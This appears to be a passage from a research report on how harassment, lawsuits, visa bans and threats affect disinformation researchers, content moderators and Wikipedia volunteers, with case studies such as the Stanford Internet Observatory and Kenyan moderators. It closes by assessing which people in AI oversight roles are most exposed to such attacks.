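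The attack made some people more willing to speak in public. Elizabeth Soda, a CDC physician, told GPB News (2025) she knew she was taking a risk, but "the line has now been officially crossed". Hundreds of current and former health department employees signed a letter asking Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, for more protection and support, according to WBHM's *After the CDC shooting, federal workers pressure RFK Jr. for more protections*. Many staff blame Kennedy for stirring up hostility because he had called the CDC a "cesspool of corruption". His department says he unequivocally condemned the attack and is committed to employees' safety.

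Others would speak only anonymously, and most of them were afraid of their employer. An employee who had hidden in a building during the shooting told NPR (2026) that she feared retribution because she wasn't authorised to speak for the agency. Of the four people Goodman quotes who gave a reason for withholding their names, one feared repercussions, one feared for her job, one wanted to protect her new employer, and the man who had been trapped outside no longer felt safe after the attack.

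## Closed programmes: the evidence from disinformation research

A university can end a line of research without anyone resigning or falling ill, by letting a grant run out, not renewing some contracts and moving the remaining staff to another topic. American disinformation researchers have faced subpoenas, lawsuits and threats since 2023. Some of their programmes closed while others continued, so comparing them may show what makes an institution yield to pressure.

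In the bribe-and-threat model, the person who values the work also suffers the punishment. At a university these are usually different people. A researcher may care about a finding enough to endure a lawsuit over it, but the university pays the lawyers, and its administrators have hundreds of other projects to protect. They lose much less than the researcher if this one ends, so they may give in to a threat that the researcher would resist.

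A lawsuit can make a programme unaffordable even if the university wins. Suppose a lab raises $2 million a year in grants, and $400,000 of that goes towards the university's buildings and administration. Grants don't usually cover lawsuits, so a case that costs $1 million a year would cost the university more than the lab contributes. Document demands also take up staff time. Administrators worry about threats against students too, because the university is responsible for them and they had little say in the lab's decisions. Many small research groups depend on short grants and contracts, so a university can let one end when its funding runs out and avoid the embarrassment of closing it.

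### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. According to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of such groups, the observatory started with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation and received $748,437 from the National Science Foundation in 2021 as part of a five-year grant.

In 2020 the observatory led the Election Integrity Partnership, which also included a team at the University of Washington. The partnership traced false claims about voting while they were still spreading. Kate Starbird, who co-founded the Washington team's research centre, describes the work in *A Battle for Better Information* (2023). Election officials reported rumours to the researchers and supplied correct information, and the researchers published their findings on how the rumours spread. Some researchers also alerted social media companies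 to posts that seemed to break the companies' rules.

Those alerts drew the attention of the House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, suspected that the government was using researchers to censor conservatives. FIRE reports that early in 2023 the committee wrote to researchers at Stanford, Washington, Clemson University and the German Marshall Fund. Stanford's response didn't satisfy the committee, which issued a subpoena and in June threatened legal action. Its demands included all communications with any company about "the accuracy or truth of content", which covers much of the work of a group that studies rumours. Nature's *Disinformation researchers under investigation* (2023) reports that at least two other congressional committees were also investigating the field.

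Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager, described the effect in an interview for Chopra and Pigman's *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'* (2024). The observatory handed over large amounts of material, and several of DiResta's colleagues gave private interviews that lasted hours. People harassed students who had worked on the project and published the students' private details. DiResta said the trolls didn't trouble her, but that a congressional committee was now helping them by issuing misleading reports and leaking material selectively.

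Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times and that Stanford spent millions of dollars on their defence. Even $2 million would be $250,000 for each member of the eight-person team. The committee also included undergraduates and graduate students in its requests and published their names.

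The founding director, Alex Stamos, left the post in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract and one other lapse, and told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere. Platformer's sources said the lab would do no more research on elections.

Stanford denies that it closed the Stanford Internet Observatory because of outside pressure. The observatory said in a statement that its founding grants would soon run out and that Stamos had stepped back earlier for personal reasons. Its work on child safety would continue under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor, along with its journal, conference and teaching programme. Staff would also study psychological and media questions about misinformation around the 2024 election. But the observatory said it remained deeply concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that chill research.

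These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DiResta also said that many contracts lapsed "for funding reasons", so the question is why nobody replaced the money. In *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (2024), Jackson interviewed researchers and funders and found that private foundations were still willing to pay for such work, but universities were holding back, sometimes by declining to raise funds for it. Jackson takes a side in this dispute, and DiResta sits on the board of the site that published the article, but the finding runs counter to Jackson's own earlier fear that donors would desert the field.

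Stanford ended its rapid-response election work, which had attracted the subpoena and the lawsuits, but kept its child safety research, which almost nobody in Congress opposes. A shortage of money alone wouldn't predict that pattern, although Hancock's own interests might, and the journal had a separate grant. The most likely explanation is that Stanford let the election work end when its grants expired, and didn't look for new money because of the attacks. Jordan claimed the outcome as a victory for free speech, but that is weak evidence of the cause, since a politician would probably claim it either way.

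Tracing election rumours, unlike running elections, is not required by law, so when Stanford stopped tracing them, the work continued only where another institution chose to do it.

### The team that continued

Starbird's team at the University of Washington had worked on the same partnership and faced much of the same hostility. Starbird received physical threats and became the subject of conspiracy theories and congressional investigations. For a time, the team went quiet on social media and declined media requests. By September 2023 it was preparing for the 2024 election, and its rapid-response programme was still active.

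Several differences may explain why Washington carried on, though two cases are too few to tell which mattered most. Starbird's centre had dozens of students, researchers and faculty members, so it could lose a few people or spend months on document requests without stopping. A professor led the public defence of the work, whereas the best-known researchers at Stanford were a director who had already stepped back and a manager on a fixed-term contract. Washington is also a state university, so it has some immunity from damages suits in federal court that a private university lacks, although it must answer public-records requests.

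Starbird's determination mattered too, and it depended partly on her private circumstances. According to Jackson, Starbird told the House committee that she would have given up this research if she had children. She also said that her students were worried about doing it. A programme can therefore survive an attack and still have trouble recruiting new researchers.

Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, laid off about a dozen people in May 2024 because of lawsuits by Elon Musk and Republican state attorneys general. The Center for Countering Digital Hate survived a lawsuit from Musk's company X, and the suit may even have given it free publicity.

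Jackson's most direct evidence of lost work is that some academics who had not been sued finished studies and then decided not to publish them, because their universities had warned that they might not pay the legal costs of a lawsuit. Only about a dozen prominent researchers had faced lawsuits at the time. Jackson doesn't say how many studies went unpublished, but they are a clear case of a chilling effect, since the work was complete and the only remaining obstacle was the risk of publishing it.

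### The case against the researchers

Critics of disinformation research think they are the ones doing the oversight. They argue that the government used universities and technology companies to suppress Americans' speech, which it can't lawfully do itself. If they are right, the end of Stanford's election work was a success for oversight.

Their evidence comes mostly from a 103-page staff report published by the House Judiciary Committee in November 2023 and from the partnership's records of the posts it had tracked. In a July 2020 email quoted by The Maine Wire, a member of the partnership wrote that it had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA" (the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency) and was in weekly contact with them. According to the Washington Examiner, the committee concluded that CISA had established the partnership and that its purpose was to identify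 election posts to censor.

The partnership flagged posts, and The Daily Signal shows examples that Twitter and Facebook later labelled. Twitter's label warned that the post was disputed and might be misleading. The people who wrote such posts probably didn't know that a university had complained, so they couldn't respond. Voters have a strong interest in knowing about an arrangement like this during an election, especially when a federal agency takes part, and without a subpoena they might never have learned the details.

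Starbird replies that the project was bipartisan, dealt only with claims about how elections work, and had no power over the companies' decisions. DiResta says the government never told the observatory to get posts removed. The email is consistent with that, because an agency can ask for a project without choosing its targets. The partnership began under President Trump, so the Biden administration can't have created it. But a CISA official with a view about which rumours were dangerous could have influenced the researchers in those weekly conversations without giving orders.

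The researchers could have avoided some of this suspicion by publishing each alert when they sent it, along with the company's response and a list of their meetings with officials. Anyone could then have checked whether they treated both parties alike.

The committee's inquiry was partly legitimate, judged by the five questions for telling scrutiny from harassment. Requesting the partnership's alerts and its correspondence with CISA was legitimate because those records could confirm or refute the charge being investigated. A demand covering years of scholarship on the truth of online content was much broader than that charge required, and publishing students' names did nothing to test it. FIRE objected to the subpoena's reach into scholarship and urged the committee to withdraw it and investigate another way.

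### What the Supreme Court left open

The argument about government pressure reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressing companies to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19. A district judge ordered the officials to stop, and an appeals court narrowed the order. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

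The majority decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case. The plaintiffs had to show that the officials had injured them and would probably do so again. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts. The companies had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement, so they might have removed the posts anyway. Researchers have the same problem when they try to attribute a resignation to harassment.

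The court didn't decide when persuasion by officials becomes unlawful coercion, or whether it had in this case. But Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) argues that the majority hinted at a view. The majority corrected several of the district judge's findings, noting, for example, that Facebook had worked with the CDC on a list of false claims without the agency demanding it.

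The three dissenting justices thought at least one plaintiff had standing and should have won. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) objects that officials often apply pressure in private, so requiring strict proof of causation makes it much harder for courts to stop them. The objection is serious because the people affected usually can't see the messages that would prove their case.

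The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the settlement binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. These agencies may not threaten the companies with punishment to get those posts suppressed, but they may still tell a company that something is false or harmful. The settlement contains no admission that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

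In April the administration settled a second case, brought by two conservative news outlets and Texas. The State Department agreed that until the end of January 2036 it would not fund or promote tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' lawful speech. DiResta argues that the government was no longer a real opponent in either case, because the new administration shared the plaintiffs' view of its predecessor. DiResta has an interest in how people read these settlements, but is right that neither proves the allegations. The Louisiana Attorney General, quoting the dissenting justices, nonetheless presents the first settlement as the end of a censorship campaign, although no court has made a final ruling on whether the campaign existed.

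### Visas for fact-checkers and moderators

On 28 May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans". The policy's first known targets, that July, were Brazilian judges.

In December the State Department extended the visa policy to ordinary jobs. NPR's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* describes a memo about H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Consular officers were to search applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and press coverage for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety (the industry's name for teams that write and apply rules on content and conduct). Officers who found evidence of censorship were to seek a refusal. A former OpenAI trust and safety worker told NPR that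 such teams also fight fraud and child sexual abuse.

Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for the risk of disinformation; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse (Poynter, 2026). Ahmed was a permanent resident, so the government declared him deportable, but a court temporarily blocked his detention. An official described the five as "illustrative not exhaustive".

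The government's argument is partly reasonable. Foreign officials can threaten American companies with large fines, and that month the European Commission had fined X about $140 million under its platform transparency rules. A country may object when another state uses such powers against its citizens' speech, and American presidents have broad discretion over who enters the country.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. He found in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026) that the coalition had standing because its members' fear of the policy had already disrupted its reports and events. Rubio had named leaders of two of the coalition's member organisations,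 told others to "reverse course", and said the department was ready to expand the list. The coalition's members could therefore point to a specific threat against people who did the same work.

Boasberg began his First Amendment analysis by asking whom the policy covered. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. The government's lawyer said that people who merely argue for content moderation, with no ties to a foreign government, had "nothing to fear". But the lawyer couldn't connect the four targets from private organisations to any use of foreign state power. The offences the department attributed to them included reports on hate speech, ratings of news sites and a petition for access to platform data.

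Boasberg then found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint, because foreigners risk losing a visa for wanting platforms to moderate more but not for wanting them to moderate less. The government argued that courts should defer to it on immigration, but Boasberg thought the policy would probably fail even the lenient test the government proposed. He also judged that the policy's unlawful uses were substantial compared with its lawful ones. These conclusions are preliminary, and he didn't rule on whether any of the five could be kept out.

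### What members stopped doing

The opinion contains unusually specific evidence of a chilling effect. Noncitizen members refused to put their names to the coalition's annual report on the field, and the coalition couldn't find members willing to talk publicly about the policy. Several asked it to remove their names from its website. Others stopped signing in at meetings or sharing what they knew with people outside the meetings. Members living in the United States missed a 2025 conference in Berlin because they feared officials wouldn't let them back in.

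The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and split its 2026 conference in two so that nobody would have to cross the border. The second gathering will cost the coalition tens of thousands of dollars that it would otherwise have spent on staff. The coalition also shelved workshops on how to get data from platforms. One member, Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, testified that she had censored her own writing and now weighs the risk of detention before accepting speaking invitations.

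The government dismissed these fears as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning that they rested only on the members' word. Most of the evidence does come from the coalition and its members, who wanted to win the case, and no trial has tested it. But members who took their names off reports or missed conferences gave something up, which makes their actions better evidence than survey answers about feeling afraid. The larger weakness is that the opinion mentions "some" or "several" members without counting them. If 20 of the 500 had withdrawn, the field would have lost little research directly, though perhaps much of its leadership, whereas losing 200 would have completely changed its work.

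Boasberg's order suspends the policy for everyone, including people outside the coalition. He refused a second request, to bar any retaliation over the lawsuit, because he thought the danger too hypothetical once he had suspended the policy. On 4 November 2026 the court granted the coalition's motion to clarify that the suspension covers a disputed "paragraph 8", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The institute, which represents the coalition, listed no appeal as of 19 November.

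Researchers can also use the suspension to measure how quickly people recover from a threat. One anonymous member testified that they would be substantially more likely to appear publicly with the coalition if the policy ended. If members' names return to the coalition's reports and website over the next year, the damage was largely reversible. If they don't, members may doubt that the suspension will last, or may have concluded that the work is too risky under any policy.

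### Harassment and lost funding

A count of publications or grants would measure the field's decline better than interviews do, but it would include losses unrelated to harassment. In 2023, the year of the first congressional letters, X, formerly Twitter, began charging more for its data than most academics could afford, and Reddit also restricted access. Starbird's team had relied on Twitter data for years. Studies of rumours on these platforms would probably have become rarer even without the congressional letters.

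Government funding shrank too. Jackson reports that in 2023 the National Institutes of Health halted a planned $150 million programme on health communication, and that some suspected political pressure. Congress stopped funding the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda in late 2024. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order that treated earlier federal work against misinformation as censorship, and federal agencies ended grants in the field that year.

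A government that stops funding a subject is making a policy choice. The choice may be foolish and may destroy more research than harassment could, but researchers have no right to a particular grant, and voters can elect people who want to spend the money elsewhere. Cutting funding becomes retaliation when officials do it to punish a particular group for what it published. The case of the Global Disinformation Index falls somewhere in between. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, stopped supporting the group even though the grant was for work outside the United States. Conservatives had attacked the group for its ratings of American news sites, and a senior House Republican sat on the endowment's board. But the endowment needs support from both parties, so it might have dropped such a controversial group without anyone telling it to.

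To isolate the effect of harassment, researchers could compare the output of people who received subpoenas or lawsuits with that of colleagues who studied similar subjects but received neither. They would need data from several years before 2023, and should end the comparison at the close of 2024, before the new administration's cuts. They should also leave out work that depended on data from X or Reddit.

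Even that comparison would probably underestimate the damage. If academics who had never faced a lawsuit also shelved finished papers, both groups would have published less, and the gap between them would be small. Researchers who use similar methods on a less contentious subject, such as online fraud, would be a better comparison group, because the attacks gave them less reason to stop publishing.

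## Exposed identities and altered decisions: the evidence from content moderation

A content moderator who fears reprisals can stay in the job and review as many posts as before, but decide some cases differently. The moderator might give a dangerous user the benefit of the doubt, leave the case for a colleague or send it to a supervisor. These changes would not appear in records of resignations, sick leave or unpublished papers.

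### How fear changes a borderline decision

Suppose a moderator is reviewing a video that may break the rules. Leaving up a video that breaks them does 10 units of harm, and so does removing one that doesn't. If *q* is the probability that this video breaks the rules, the expected harm is 10*q* from leaving it up and 10(1 − *q*) from removing it. The moderator should therefore remove it whenever *q* is above 50 percent.

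Now suppose the video comes from an armed group that threatens people who remove its material, and the moderator counts that danger as a further loss of 4 units. The expected loss from removal is now 10(1 − *q*) + 4, so removing the video is better than leaving it up only when *q* is above 70 percent. The moderator can also pass the case to a supervisor, which avoids the danger but loses 6 units to delay and extra work. With these invented numbers, the decisions change as follows.

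| How sure the moderator is that the video breaks the rules | Without a threat | With a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | Leaves it up | Leaves it up |
| 50–60% | Removes it | Leaves it up |
| 60–80% | Removes it | Passes it on |
| Above 80% | Removes it | Removes it |

The moderator still removes the most obvious violations, so an audit of those cases would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, a platform would have to check whether borderline decisions about groups that make threats take longer or go to a supervisor more often than borderline decisions about other groups. Platforms have the records to check this, but outsiders usually can't see them.

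### The Facebook leak

In 2016 a software fault at Facebook showed moderators' personal profiles to the administrators of groups they policed, some of whom were suspected terrorists. *Facebook Accidentally Leaked the Identities of Its Content Moderators to Suspected Terrorists* (Jenkins, 2017) reports that the fault affected more than 1,000 workers in 22 departments. Forty of them worked on terrorist content in Dublin, and Facebook treated six of them as high priority because suspected terrorists had probably seen their profiles. According to ITPro's *Facebook mistakenly reveals moderators to 'terrorists'*, Facebook fixed the fault on 16 November, two weeks after discovering it.

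One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, learned that seven people linked to a suspected terrorist group had viewed his profile. He told the Guardian, which broke the story in June 2017, that terrorists had kidnapped and killed members of his family. Facebook offered the workers at greatest risk a home alarm system, transport to work and counselling. Its head of investigations told him there was "a good chance" that the suspects would never notice the names. Quartz reports that he quit and hid in eastern Europe for five months, until his savings ran out and he had to return to Dublin. He then brought a legal claim against Facebook and CPL, the firm that had hired him.

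Facebook said it had no evidence that anyone had threatened the workers or their families. AP adds that the company found no sign that suspected members of Islamic State had viewed the profiles. That denial covers only Islamic State, although the groups reportedly also had ties to Hezbollah and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Nobody seems to have attacked a moderator, and the known harm comes from fear of an attack. The press reports describe what one of the six high-priority workers did, but it would be more useful to know whether the others became slower to remove terrorist groups.

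### Threats from an Ethiopian armed group

In 2023, 185 moderators in Kenya sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and two contractors. They said one contractor, Sama, had dismissed them for trying to organise a union, and that a blacklist then kept them from getting the same jobs at the other, Majorel. In December 2024 Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, filed new evidence about threats from the Oromo Liberation Army (OLA), a rebel group in Ethiopia. Some of the moderators had removed the group's videos.

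Abdikadir Alio Guyo said in an affidavit that the OLA had told moderators to stop taking down its content or face "dire consequences", and that his supervisor dismissed his concerns. Hamza Diba Tubi received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and said he had been afraid to visit his family in Ethiopia since. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024), the moderators say Sama first accused them of faking the messages. It later agreed to investigate and sent one moderator, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safehouse. Sama told Reuters it could not comment on the allegations. Meta and the OLA did not respond.

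These are one side's claims in a lawsuit over dismissals, and the moderators have an interest in making Sama look careless. But the safehouse suggests that Sama came to believe at least one of the threats. The affidavits are evidence of fear, but Reuters mentions nothing in them about moderators leaving more of the group's videos online. If the account is accurate, though, Sama's first reaction made them more likely to do so. In the example above, the frightened moderator lost 6 units by passing a case on. The loss would be greater if the supervisor thought the moderator had invented the threat, and at 7 units or more the moderator would stop passing cases on and leave up every video below the 70 percent mark.

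### Yoel Roth and Twitter

In May 2020, Yoel Roth, later Twitter's head of trust and safety, led the team that first put a fact-checking label on a tweet by Donald Trump, in which Trump said that postal voting was prone to fraud. The next morning, a White House adviser named Roth in public. The New York Post then ran a cover showing old tweets in which Roth had mocked Trump and other Republicans, and Trump called him a "hater". For months, strangers called for him to be fired, jailed or killed.

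A second wave of harassment followed in December 2022. Roth had resigned by then, and Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, was giving internal documents known as the Twitter Files to selected writers. Musk also posted an excerpt from Roth's doctoral dissertation and accused him of advocating the sexualisation of children. According to Fortune (2022), the dissertation argued that the dating app Grindr should focus on keeping young users safe instead of trying to shut out under-18s, who get in anyway. Roth told Congress that he had to leave his home and sell it after the *Daily Mail* published where he lived (Bove, 2023, *Twitter’s ex-safety chief says he got a ‘wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats’*).

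Some of the scrutiny was fair. A moderator's old jokes about one party are relevant when that moderator rules on politicians' posts. In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Twitter also blocked links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. In the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023), the chairman, James Comer, accuses Twitter's staff of making such decisions "on the fly", often against the company's published policies. Roth (2023), in *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, agrees that blocking the story was a mistake and says he had recommended the milder step of stopping Twitter's algorithms from promoting it. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2022) had nonetheless described him in a letter as "central to suppressing information".

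In a September 2023 New York Times essay, which Portside reposted as *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn’t an Accident*, Roth argues that the attacks were a successful strategy to make platforms hesitate. He writes that managers encouraged staff to find solutions, within the rules, that would spare the company angry press coverage, hearings and harassment of employees. During the Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, his team recommended banning Trump. The chief executive, Jack Dorsey, overruled the team and suspended the account for 12 hours, then banned it two days later. Roth adds that Twitter let Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene break its rules at least five times before banning one of her accounts.

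The encouragement to avoid trouble is the strongest evidence here, because Roth was there and harassment was one of the stated concerns. Dorsey's decision is more ambiguous. By Roth's account, Twitter had debated for years whether to label Trump's tweets, so it was already hesitant before anyone attacked Roth. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former member of Twitter's safety policy team, testified that the company changed rules that would have marked Trump's tweets as violations. The committee's senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, said managers "did not want to cross Donald Trump". A company may be reluctant to cross a president because he can regulate it or because he attracts users, even if its staff are safe. The five violations are also hard to interpret without knowing how many Twitter usually allowed.

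Roth's examples from India are stronger. In 2021 police visited two Twitter offices after the company fact-checked a ruling-party politician, and went to an employee's home after the government asked it to block accounts involved in protests. Executives then required top-level approval for any potentially sensitive action in India, a rule that Roth says applied nowhere else. When Twitter wanted to expose a propaganda campaign by a branch of the Indian military, its lawyers warned that local staff could be charged with sedition, which can carry the death penalty. The company waited more than a year to disclose the campaign and didn't name the government as its source. Roth links the approval rule, the delay and the omission to the danger to staff. The evidence rests on Roth's word, though, and it concerns police, who are a far more serious threat than a hostile crowd.

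Reason's *A Former Twitter Executive's Highly Selective Concern About 'Coercive Influences'* objects that Roth equates criticism with police visits. Trump's "hater" tweet and the cable news commentary were lawful speech, and Roth says nothing about the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts. Reason relied partly on the appeals court ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court later reversed. The omission still weakens Roth's essay, since officials who demand removals can distort decisions as much as officials who resent them. The legal distinction is also sound, but it doesn't settle whether decisions changed, because a president's lawful insult can still set off threats.

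### Volunteers who moderate

Volunteers do much of the moderation on Wikipedia and Reddit. Wikipedia publishes almost everything its volunteers do, so researchers can study them on a larger scale than any platform has allowed for its paid staff.

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages. They used software to identify toxic comments, then counted the days on which each recipient edited in the 100 days before and after the comment. They compared these recipients with equally active editors who had received a non-toxic comment. On the English Wikipedia, editors who received a toxic comment lost about 1.2 more active days than the comparison group. This difference ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the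 French.

A loss of about one day in 100 is small for one person, but some recipients of toxic comments stopped editing altogether. Editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment than after a contribution that attracted none, however many contributions they had made. Newcomers are the most likely to leave. On English Wikipedia, 47 percent of editors leave after their first contribution, while the risk of leaving after the hundredth is 0.7 percent. Smirnov and colleagues also simulated 1,000 new editors and found that about 200 stayed in a non-toxic environment and almost none in a toxic one. The toxic scenario applies the risk of leaving after a toxic comment to every contribution, an extreme that no real edition approaches.

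The main doubt is whether the abuse itself causes editors to give up. People often write toxic comments in response to a disputed edit, and an editor may give up because others deleted the edit, whatever they said about it. Matching editors by activity doesn't rule this out. More severe comments had larger effects, as one would expect if the abuse itself did harm, but the worst abuse may also follow the worst disputes.

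Administrators, who can delete pages and block users, seem more resilient. For *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, invited all 1,285 administrators of six language editions to take a survey in late 2024. Of these, 805 (63 percent) responded, a far higher rate than in the surveys of election officials. Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported abuse or harassment, yet 87 percent said they rarely or never considered quitting, so at least half had faced abuse and still given little thought to leaving.

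The survey misses administrators who had already left, but Wikipedia's logs include them. Of the 21 editions with the most active administrators, fourteen have fewer of them than in 2018. Yearly departures stayed fairly steady, and in ten of the fourteen the decline came mainly from too few people joining. This suggests that harassment isn't what is making these groups shrink, although constant harassment could still be driving out a steady number of administrators each year.

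Harassment may do more to keep people from applying, as the bribe-and-threat model predicts. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also surveyed 2,244 editors who were eligible to become administrators. Among those with little interest, 35 percent cited conflict with other editors (55 percent on the French edition), but more said they would rather edit (66 percent) or that the work took too much time (55 percent). Conflict also covers much more than harassment. *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, a survey of people who had moderated Facebook groups and Reddit communities, traced much of their distress to fellow moderators, team leaders' behaviour and a lack of time.

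An extra step in the appeals process can shield moderators from abusive users. In a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users, researchers tested AppealMod, a system that asks banned users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. Many abusive users gave up at that point. Moderators saw less than 10 percent of the toxically worded appeals, and granted about as many appeals as in the control group.

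Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so exposure is a serious threat to them. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* describes open attempts to dox editors and pressure from the Delhi High Court to identify some of them in a defamation case. In June 2026 editors banned Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who accuses it of abandoning neutrality. The official reasons were that he had recruited outsiders to influence Wikipedia's discussions and was not there to build the encyclopedia. The Signpost (2026) reports that many editors also thought his actions amounted to calls to expose editors' real names. His complaint about neutrality deserves an answer on its merits, which doesn't require identifying editors.

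One long-time volunteer argues in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* that political threats have mainly made editors feel a greater duty to readers, and that this has raised standards. That is one person's impression, but researchers could test it by comparing administrators' public records of blocks and deletions on the disputed topic, before and after they were outed, with those of colleagues who stayed anonymous.

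### Why platforms retreated

Several large platforms now moderate less than they did in 2021. Roth attributes this partly to fear of attacks on employees, though he also mentions cost-cutting. The companies give other reasons. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election, saying that removing them could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's American fact-checking programme in January 2025. He said that moderation had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, and called the recent elections a cultural tipping point towards free speech.

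Zuckerberg's explanation combines a change in his views with his reading of the political climate, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. Commercial interest doesn't clearly favor more or less moderation either. Roth says Twitter's research found that some users left because it moderated too little and others because it moderated too much.

The pattern of cuts gives some indication of why a company reduced moderation. A company that mainly wants to save money would probably also cut uncontroversial work, such as removing spam. One that has come to value free speech would probably loosen its rules for all political sides and in all countries. One that fears for its staff would probably cut back most where someone has threatened them and keep its old rules elsewhere.

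By that test, India is the clearest case of intimidation. In early 2023 Twitter agreed to restrict posts critical of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, though it had resisted such requests before. Elon Musk, its new owner, explained that Twitter would comply with the law rather than see its staff go to prison. In the United States, Twitter's retreat probably owes more to Musk's own opinions, since he had promised to loosen the rules and joined in the attacks on the people who had enforced them. Meta's change is the hardest to classify. Its managers may sincerely have concluded that they had removed too much, but they also had good reason to reach that conclusion if they expected hostility from the incoming government.

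### Why contractors carry more of the risk

Companies have reportedly paid a single contractor as much as $500 million a year to review content, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025). Little of that money reaches the people who do the reviewing. The Dublin moderator earned €13 an hour. Assuming a 40-hour week, he would have lost more than €11,000 in wages during his five months in hiding, on top of the savings he spent. Staying safe was expensive for Roth too, but he owned a house he could sell.

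The law is harder for contractors to use. Meta argued in two cases that Kenyan courts had no power to hear moderators' claims because it isn't a Kenyan company. The Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* reports that the courts have rejected this argument three times. The moderators still had to spend time and money establishing that they could sue in Kenya.

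Contractors also have little chance to answer an accusation in public. Roth could reply in the New York Times and before Congress, where he pointed out that the Twitter Files had harmed much more junior employees. Strangers published the private details of some employees in the Philippines and threatened their families. Even James Baker, Twitter's former deputy general counsel, said at the same hearing that non-disclosure agreements restricted what he could say. A moderator under a similar agreement might not be able to afford a lawyer to explain what it allows.

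Moderators also don't control the information that exposes them. Facebook's system tied their work to their personal profiles, and the company started developing separate accounts for it only after the leak. A later owner of Twitter chose to leave ordinary employees' names in the first releases of internal documents, which included messages they had written for work. Even people who never post their address online can't refuse to appear in an employer's logs. A record of moderation work can also cause other trouble, as the American visa policy showed.

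These workers rarely make the rules that anger people. Alewiya Mohammed, who supervised dozens of the moderators in Kenya, said in an affidavit that she felt trapped reviewing hateful posts that Meta's policies did not allow her team to remove. The Indian employees the police visited couldn't have granted the government's demands, because managers in California made the decisions. The threats still worked because the managers didn't want their staff to go to prison.

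## How exposed AI oversight roles are

People who want to punish an oversight body go after whoever they can reach, as Indian police did with Twitter's local staff. Those targets may have had little say in the decision that provoked the attack. People in AI oversight roles differ widely in how easy they are to reach and how much harm an attack on them would do.

### What made people targets

Strangers can easily find people whose names are public. Election chiefs are listed in public directories, whereas Facebook's moderators were hard to find until a 2016 leak.

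The decision also has to hurt someone's interests. Election chiefs left more often where the vote was close, and Stanford dropped its election research but kept its less controversial work on child safety.

Many people make unpopular decisions without facing mass harassment, but that often changes when a prominent person singles them out. After a White House adviser publicly named Yoel Roth, strangers called for him to be jailed or killed.

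The same attack harms small teams more. A burst of records requests could overwhelm the three academics at the Climatic Research Unit, and the University of Washington's large centre survived hostility similar to what Stanford's small team faced. Attacks also do more harm when institutional backing is weak. Moderators in Kenya say their employer at first accused them of faking the threats they received from an armed group.

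People in AI oversight roles are more likely to be attacked if they are publicly named, if their decisions cause others significant losses, or if someone prominent accuses them. Having few colleagues and weak backing mainly makes an attack more harmful, although an attacker who knows about these weaknesses may choose a target because of them.

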